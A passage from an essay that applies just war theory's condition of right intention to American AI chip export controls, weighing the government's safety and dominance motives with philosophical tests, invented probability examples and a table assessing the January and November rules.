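Some proposals go much further than refusing to sell. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to gain overwhelming power or lose control of it. They might begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope the threat will stop anyone from seeking such power.

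Code that quietly ruins a training run may hurt nobody, and it is debatable whether using it counts as force. Bombing a data centre does count, so the usual conditions for going to war apply directly, and such a strike would have trouble meeting most of them. Training a powerful model isn't an armed attack, so the strike would be preventive. It would not be a last resort if the attacker had never offered a joint slowdown with inspections. It might also fail, since engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy in another building. It would be hard to call proportionate if the target country had nuclear weapons and might use them.

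Threatening an attack is different from carrying it out, and a threat that prevents a dangerous project without an attack may do a lot of good. But a government has to prepare to carry out its threat if it wants to be believed, and it may then have to choose between a wrongful attack and a loss of credibility. NATO was in a similar position over Kosovo, when its threats against Milošević became one of its reasons for bombing Yugoslavia.

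If a bid for dominance gives other states just cause for sabotage, American politicians who promise dominance for generations give China just cause too. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI of human-level generality, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before their advantage became permanent. The lead that Amodei wants so that there is time for caution could therefore reduce the time the United States has.

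Right intention matters at least as much for a strike as for an armed rescue, because the same missiles can stop one reckless project or cripple a rival's whole industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government that wanted only to stop a dangerous project would spare the computers that serve hospitals and banks. It would also say in advance under what conditions it would call off the attack, and let foreign inspectors into its own data centres.

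## Which views of right intention carry over to AI controls?

A proposed treaty contains something like a right-intention clause for attacks on AI projects. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and could take limited military action against anyone who tried. They could attack only after diplomacy had failed, and would have to aim at preventing superintelligence and stop once the threat was gone. *Article XII*, a draft of such a clause from If Anyone Builds It, relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. That legal basis is doubtful because building an AI system isn't an armed attack.

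The drafters say they specified when an attack is acceptable partly to prevent misuse, which the 2001 commission also worried about in humanitarian intervention. Like the commission, they limit what a state may try to achieve, not how it may feel. A government could be glad to see its rival's project destroyed, as long as it didn't pursue any further aim.

Other writers have applied just war theory to peacetime. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, wants international law to adopt principles of just preparation for war, because designers build legal and policy choices into military technology long before anyone uses it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that such principles can reduce the risk that a state's AI weapons will lead it to start or fight a war unjustly. Chapa (2025), a former chief responsible AI ethics officer at the US Department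 of the Air Force, gave a lecture that aimed to connect just war principles, technology and the competition between the United States and China.

The two works on just preparation mainly concern the weapons a state develops for itself, not the technology it keeps from others. No published work seems to apply right intention to a chip rule. Tesón, Frowe, Kamm and Jeangène Vilmer wrote about war, so the verdicts on AI controls below are extensions of their views, not judgments they have made.

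### The main-purpose test

The 2001 commission required an intervener's primary purpose to be halting or averting human suffering. Read literally, that requirement is too strict for AI controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule would fail it because the bureau named technological superiority as an aim and didn't mention suffering, yet superiority could be a means to safety, as Amodei argues. Under the United Nations Panel's version, the test is whether the primary purpose is to avert a threat to a state or to people, so it fits AI controls better.

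The Bureau of Industry and Security did put national security first, writing that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". However, it wrote this to explain why the rule was exempt from a presidential order on deregulation, and it could write the same about almost any export control. The sentence also describes a benefit, which a rule can have whatever the Bureau's motives were.

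To pass the test, a government would have to name the danger and set terms that follow from it. For example, it might base a cap on the computing power needed to train a model that could help someone design a pathogen, whereas the January rule bases its cap on American purchases. The government would also have to promise to lift the restriction when the danger has passed, or at least to review it on a fixed date, much as the commission expected interveners to promise to hand back territory. The Bureau did not promise either in January.

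Even so, the mention of superiority in a text doesn't prove that it was the main motive. The Japan Times (2023) reported that President Biden presented the first controls, in October 2022, partly as a chance for American industry to become competitive again. Officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also had a second agenda, arms control. They hoped that the Chinese military would develop AI weapons more slowly without the chips, giving governments time to work out rules for such weapons. The self-interested reason was therefore the public one, whereas a pretext usually hides self-interest.

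It is harder to find out how a government ranks its reasons for a chip restriction than for a war. An army has to choose between guarding a refugee camp and guarding an oilfield, and reporters can see which it chose. A government that wants safety and one that wants dominance would both block sales of the same chips, so a government that wants both might keep blocking them for decades without having to choose between its aims.

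But if outsiders wrongly trust a government, the mistake does less harm, at least at first, when the government is restricting chips than when it is going to war. In a war, people will die before anyone discovers the mistake. A government can usually lift chip restrictions later, though by then some companies may have lost their business and some patients may have missed a cure. Officials also make licensing decisions all the time, so evidence about their priorities accumulates while the policy is still in force.

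The main-purpose test is therefore of little use for AI controls if it requires weighing a government's reasons against each other. It is more useful if it requires protection to take priority whenever the aims conflict, because observers can look for those conflicts and see which aim the government puts first.

### Tesón and the intended act

Tesón would set the government's motives aside and ask what it is trying to do. The verdict depends on whether we describe that aim as "reducing danger" or "staying ahead". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that American policy aims to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own. If that is right, the government intends to stay ahead, and reducing danger is at most a motive for doing so.

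The November rule is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its restrictions to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It gave protective reasons, such as preventing cyberattacks and the development of more effective weapons. But the rule could succeed in holding these companies back even if the Chinese military developed the same weapons in some other way, so by Tesón's test the protection is a motive and not part of the intention.

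The result is different for a narrower restriction. If a government refuses to sell chips to a laboratory that makes biological weapons, the refusal itself makes those weapons harder to develop, so it would be artificial to say that the government intends only to withhold chips and merely hopes for fewer weapons. The January condition against sales for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work is a restriction of this kind. When a restriction covers more buyers, more has to happen between the refusal and any protection, which makes it harder to count the protection as part of what the government is doing.

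Tesón's thief has to intend free elections because he can't get the tyrant's money without them. A government that wants to dominate AI can do so without making AI safe. It would be in the thief's position if, for instance, other countries refused to buy any American AI system that had not passed demanding safety tests. It would then have to make its systems safer to profit from its lead.

Failing Tesón's test matters less for a chip rule than for a war. A war that isn't a rescue needs some other justification, and there are very few. Governments restrict trade for many ordinary reasons, and a government that wants to stay ahead in AI can openly defend its controls as economic policy. But it can't then cite the prevention of a catastrophe to excuse burdens that economic policy wouldn't justify, such as ruining a Chinese start-up that designs proteins. Tesón's view thus supports narrow controls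 on dangerous buyers, but it supports limiting a whole country's chips only if the government has a definite plan to use the time it gains for safety.

### Frowe, Kamm and controls that work

Frowe's test is whether the restriction can reasonably be expected to help. Her criteria need some adjustment because she was writing about force, which she permits only when nothing else could avert serious violations of people's rights. For a refusal to sell, it seems enough that the danger is serious, that no less burdensome measure would work equally well, and that the benefits are proportionate to the harms. On this view, a restriction that meets these conditions is permissible even if the government cares only about its lead in AI. This seems right, because if withholding chips made an engineered pandemic less likely, the officials' selfishness would give people in Lagos or Shanghai no reason to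 want the sale to go ahead.

The American controls are much less certain to meet these conditions. Chatham House expects export controls alone to largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling. Even if the controls succeed, they may create other dangers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. They might also start a preventive war if they feared that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage.

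We therefore have to consider the net effect. Suppose that controls reduce the chance of a disaster caused by a Chinese AI project from 3% to 2%, but increase the chance of an equally terrible war over AI from 1% to 1.5%. The total risk falls by half a percentage point. If the chance of war rises to 2.5% instead, the controls do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, and a government that wants a lead has a reason to pay attention only to the lower risk of a Chinese AI disaster.

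This uncertainty also affects Kamm's conditions. Weden *knows* that its war will end a genocide, but no government knows that a chip restriction will prevent a catastrophe. AI controls can meet the conditions only if we require a well-founded belief that the restriction makes a catastrophe less likely, rather than knowledge that it will prevent one.

Kamm's other condition concerns what the government would have done if the restriction had no protective effect. Blum and Goldberg doubt that jurors can reliably answer such questions, especially about strangers who have to decide in a moment whether to use force. The question is easier to answer for an export rule, because officials have time to think and must decide what to exempt. The November exemption for recommender systems, which are valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, suggests that officials would also have left other uses unrestricted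 if they had seen no military or intelligence threat in them.

The answer is different if the danger is that developers will lose control of AI. Even if engineers had proved that no AI system could escape human control, the government would apparently have imposed the same January and November rules. So it seems to meet Kamm's condition for military threats but not for uncontrolled AI. According to Tadros, Kamm may not insist on the condition, in which case the restriction is permissible as long as it reduces the risk.

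Kamm's view is easier to accept for chip controls than for war, because Tadros's main objection to it depends on people's right not to be killed. But a government's freedom to refuse a sale still has limits, whatever its motive. Blum and Goldberg cite a 1908 Vermont case in which people tied their boat to a private dock to shelter from a storm. Although landowners may usually turn people away, the court held the dock's owner liable for forcing them back out. Similarly, a government may lose its freedom to refuse a sale if refusing would lead to many deaths and avert only a small danger.

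According to Blum and Goldberg, Kamm also concedes that an opportunist's act may be wrong if it shows that he is likely to break the rules again, with bad results. This could matter for export controls, which involve a long series of decisions. A government that restricts chips only to stay ahead will have no reason to continue if it decides that selling them would keep it further ahead. Frowe and Kamm's approach therefore justifies a restriction for as long as it reduces a serious risk, and someone has to keep checking that it does.

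### Where a lead and safety come apart

Under the compatibility test, a government can want to stay ahead as long as this doesn't work against its protective aim. The two motives may be fully compatible when the government refuses to sell chips. They are more likely to conflict later, when it decides how to use the time it has gained.

A government could use the extra time to slow down and work on safety, as Amodei proposes. Chatham House instead describes the United States using it to advance its own AI. Without additional safety work, the United States may then build the dangerous systems just as soon, in which case the controls would affect only who builds them first. The same chip rule can therefore pass or fail the compatibility test, depending on how the government uses the time.

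A government might go further and remove safety rules at home to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that states that do this accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit, and that racing without safeguards makes them less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from premises that supporters of a race accept. It assumes that states mainly want to survive, and argues that a race to superintelligence defeats that aim. If this is right, a state's wish for a lead can make that state less safe, along with everyone else.

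*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a state's self-interest can also favour a moratorium on superintelligence under certain conditions. It finds signs that states increasingly see losing control of superintelligence as harmful, which makes those conditions more likely.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally matched states each value being first at 100. If both race, each has a 50% chance of being first, and there is a 10% chance that someone loses control of the AI, which would mean a loss of C for each state. The expected value of racing is then 50 − 0.1C for each state. If a moratorium is worth 0 to each, both prefer it when C is more than 500.

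However, if one state stops, the other could carry on alone and be sure to come first. Suppose that, because it no longer has to hurry, it runs only a 5% risk of losing control. It can then expect 100 − 0.05C, so it will be tempted to cheat unless C is more than 2,000. If C is between 500 and 2,000, the moratorium is in both states' interests but needs inspections. Above 2,000, even a completely selfish government would keep to it without them.

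Whether self-interest is compatible with safety therefore depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. The dangers the Bureau listed in November didn't include losing control of a model, so the rule is no evidence that American officials put C anywhere near that high.

The compatibility test had a gap when applied to armed rescue, because it protected only the people the intervener was supposed to save. The gap is smaller for AI controls if the danger is worldwide. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* points out that chip restrictions aimed mainly at China can affect developing countries everywhere. Indonesia, for example, is one of the five countries where the November rule favours American companies. If AI could endanger everyone, Indonesians are among the people the rule should protect, so it counts against the rule if officials also wanted to win Indonesia's cloud market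 for American companies. That motive is plausible, since the Bureau of Industry and Security said when announcing the rule that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

The compatibility test carries over well, and it is easier to apply than the main-purpose test because nobody has to know which motive is stronger. But we can't use it to reach a final judgment on a chip rule the day the rule takes effect, because a government that passes the test at first may fail it later by using its lead to develop AI faster.

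### Four tests of the American rules

On the evidence view, motives matter because they help predict what a government will do when safety conflicts with its own advantage. The table applies four tests to the January and November rules and gives two readings of each result. The readings are inferences from the government's conduct, not officials' own explanations.

| Test | What the government did | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading |
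|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept a gain in safety that reduces its lead? | Neither rule trades any of the American lead for safety | Export officials can't inspect models or negotiate a joint slowdown, so that work belongs to others | It wants the lead for its own sake |
| Does it accept similar limits itself? | Neither rule limits training in the United States, and the November rule exempts American companies from the new licences for five countries | Export rules don't cover training at home, and American courts can punish American companies | It thinks AI is dangerous only in foreign hands |
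| Does it relax the control for revenue? | In January it opened the way to H200 sales and arranged to take 25% | The H200 is an older chip, and selling it may keep China dependent on American technology | It will accept some danger if the price is right |
| Does it submit to outside review? | The January rule took effect without public comment; the November rule took effect at once, with comments open until 19 January 2027 | The law exempts export rules from prior comment, and advance notice would let buyers stockpile chips | Officials didn't want to defend their reasons before acting |

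The government was willing to let the November rule cost American companies some sales, but it did so to increase its lead. The rule therefore doesn't show whether the government would give up any of that lead for safety.

The timing is also ambiguous. According to Rhodium Group, the government issued the rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. It may have cared enough about security to risk spoiling the meeting, or it may have wanted something to trade there. We will have better evidence if the government ever relaxes the rule as part of a deal. It would be much more reassuring if China promised inspections of its AI companies in return than if it promised to buy more soybeans.

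The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed makes the rule itself weaker evidence of the government's aims. Morrison Foerster notes that commentators were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress at the time. A government in that position would probably have tightened the controls whatever it intended.

**Accepting similar limits.** In November the government also formally dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights. The classification limited where American developers could send their models, but not what they could train. Nobody had ever enforced it, so dropping it counts only slightly against the government.

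The lack of limits at home is more important. American companies could lose control of AI too, so the lack of domestic limits is fairly strong evidence that the controls aren't meant to prevent uncontrolled AI. It is only weak evidence against a military aim. Other laws could still provide the missing limits.

The January policy, which relaxes the control for revenue, does worst on this test because the government gets a 25% share. Trump and Jensen Huang brokered the arrangement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

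Officials also seem to have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The policy allowed the sales, so this could be ordinary impatience with a slow office. It is more worrying if staff were using the time to check the buyers.

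The number of chips approved for China is hard to reconcile with the November rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The Bureau approved the 879,000 chips, made by Nvidia and AMD, between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records don't confirm that any arrived. If they were all H200s, the Bureau approved more than 1,100 times as much computing power as a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

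Officials could answer that they had vetted the buyers of the approved chips but often knew nothing about the companies that rented chips in Malaysia. That explains why they would want a licence for renting, but not why they found so much computing power in China acceptable. Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department wrote the November rule, still said that older Nvidia chips for China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

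Nvidia decided on its own to stop selling the chips, and the government had not withdrawn its permission, so the decision is no evidence of the government's aims. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast.

**Outside review.** Congress has examined the policy more closely than anyone else outside the administration. The licensing records it released are a good example of what it can find, but they came out months after the Bureau had approved the chips. Many members also want a lead over China as much as the administration does, so they are better placed to discover that officials approved too many chip sales than to ask whether a lead makes anyone safer.

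The comment period on the November rule could bring in other views. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting, and thinks the Bureau made contestable claims about the legal status of existing data centres. Companies will probably write mostly about their own costs, and the Chinese public and others the rule affects have no comparable lawyers.

### Three possible aims

We can combine some of this evidence by comparing three possible main aims for the November rule: denying China military uses of AI, staying ahead, and preventing uncontrolled AI. Suppose all three are equally likely at first. The Bureau's list of the dangers of advanced models leaves out loss of control. Suppose the chance of that omission is 90% if the main aim is military, 90% if it is to stay ahead, and 20% if it is to prevent uncontrolled AI. The probability of the third aim then falls from 33% to 10%,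 and the other two rise to 45% each.

The exemption for recommender systems helps to distinguish between those two. Suppose officials would include it 60% of the time if they had a military aim, 30% if they wanted to stay ahead, and 40% if they feared uncontrolled AI. The probabilities of these aims then become about 61%, 30% and 9%. These numbers are invented, and a government can have more than one important aim. Still, the same rule can be quite good evidence of one protective aim and evidence against another. A critic who says that the government doesn't care about AI safety and an official who says that it cares about security could both be right.

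The January rule would give a different result because of its cap and the government's share of the proceeds. Averaging the two would be a mistake. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so it is better evidence of their aims than of the Commerce Department's. To predict what the government will do next, we also need to know which of them will be in charge.

Foreign governments are trying to make the same prediction. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026), The Steady State and Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control under Biden, argue that a government that relaxes its controls to suit business must explain whose interests it is serving. The article overstates its case by saying that officials simply ignored the existing regulations. The Bureau formally changed them in January.

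But it also makes a practical point that applies to all the views in this section. Export controls work best when other countries that could supply similar goods restrict them too, and those countries will want to know whether Washington puts money or security first. If they conclude it is money, they have less reason to turn away Chinese customers. The controls will then protect fewer people, so even someone who follows Frowe and cares only about results has a reason to care how the American government's motives appear.
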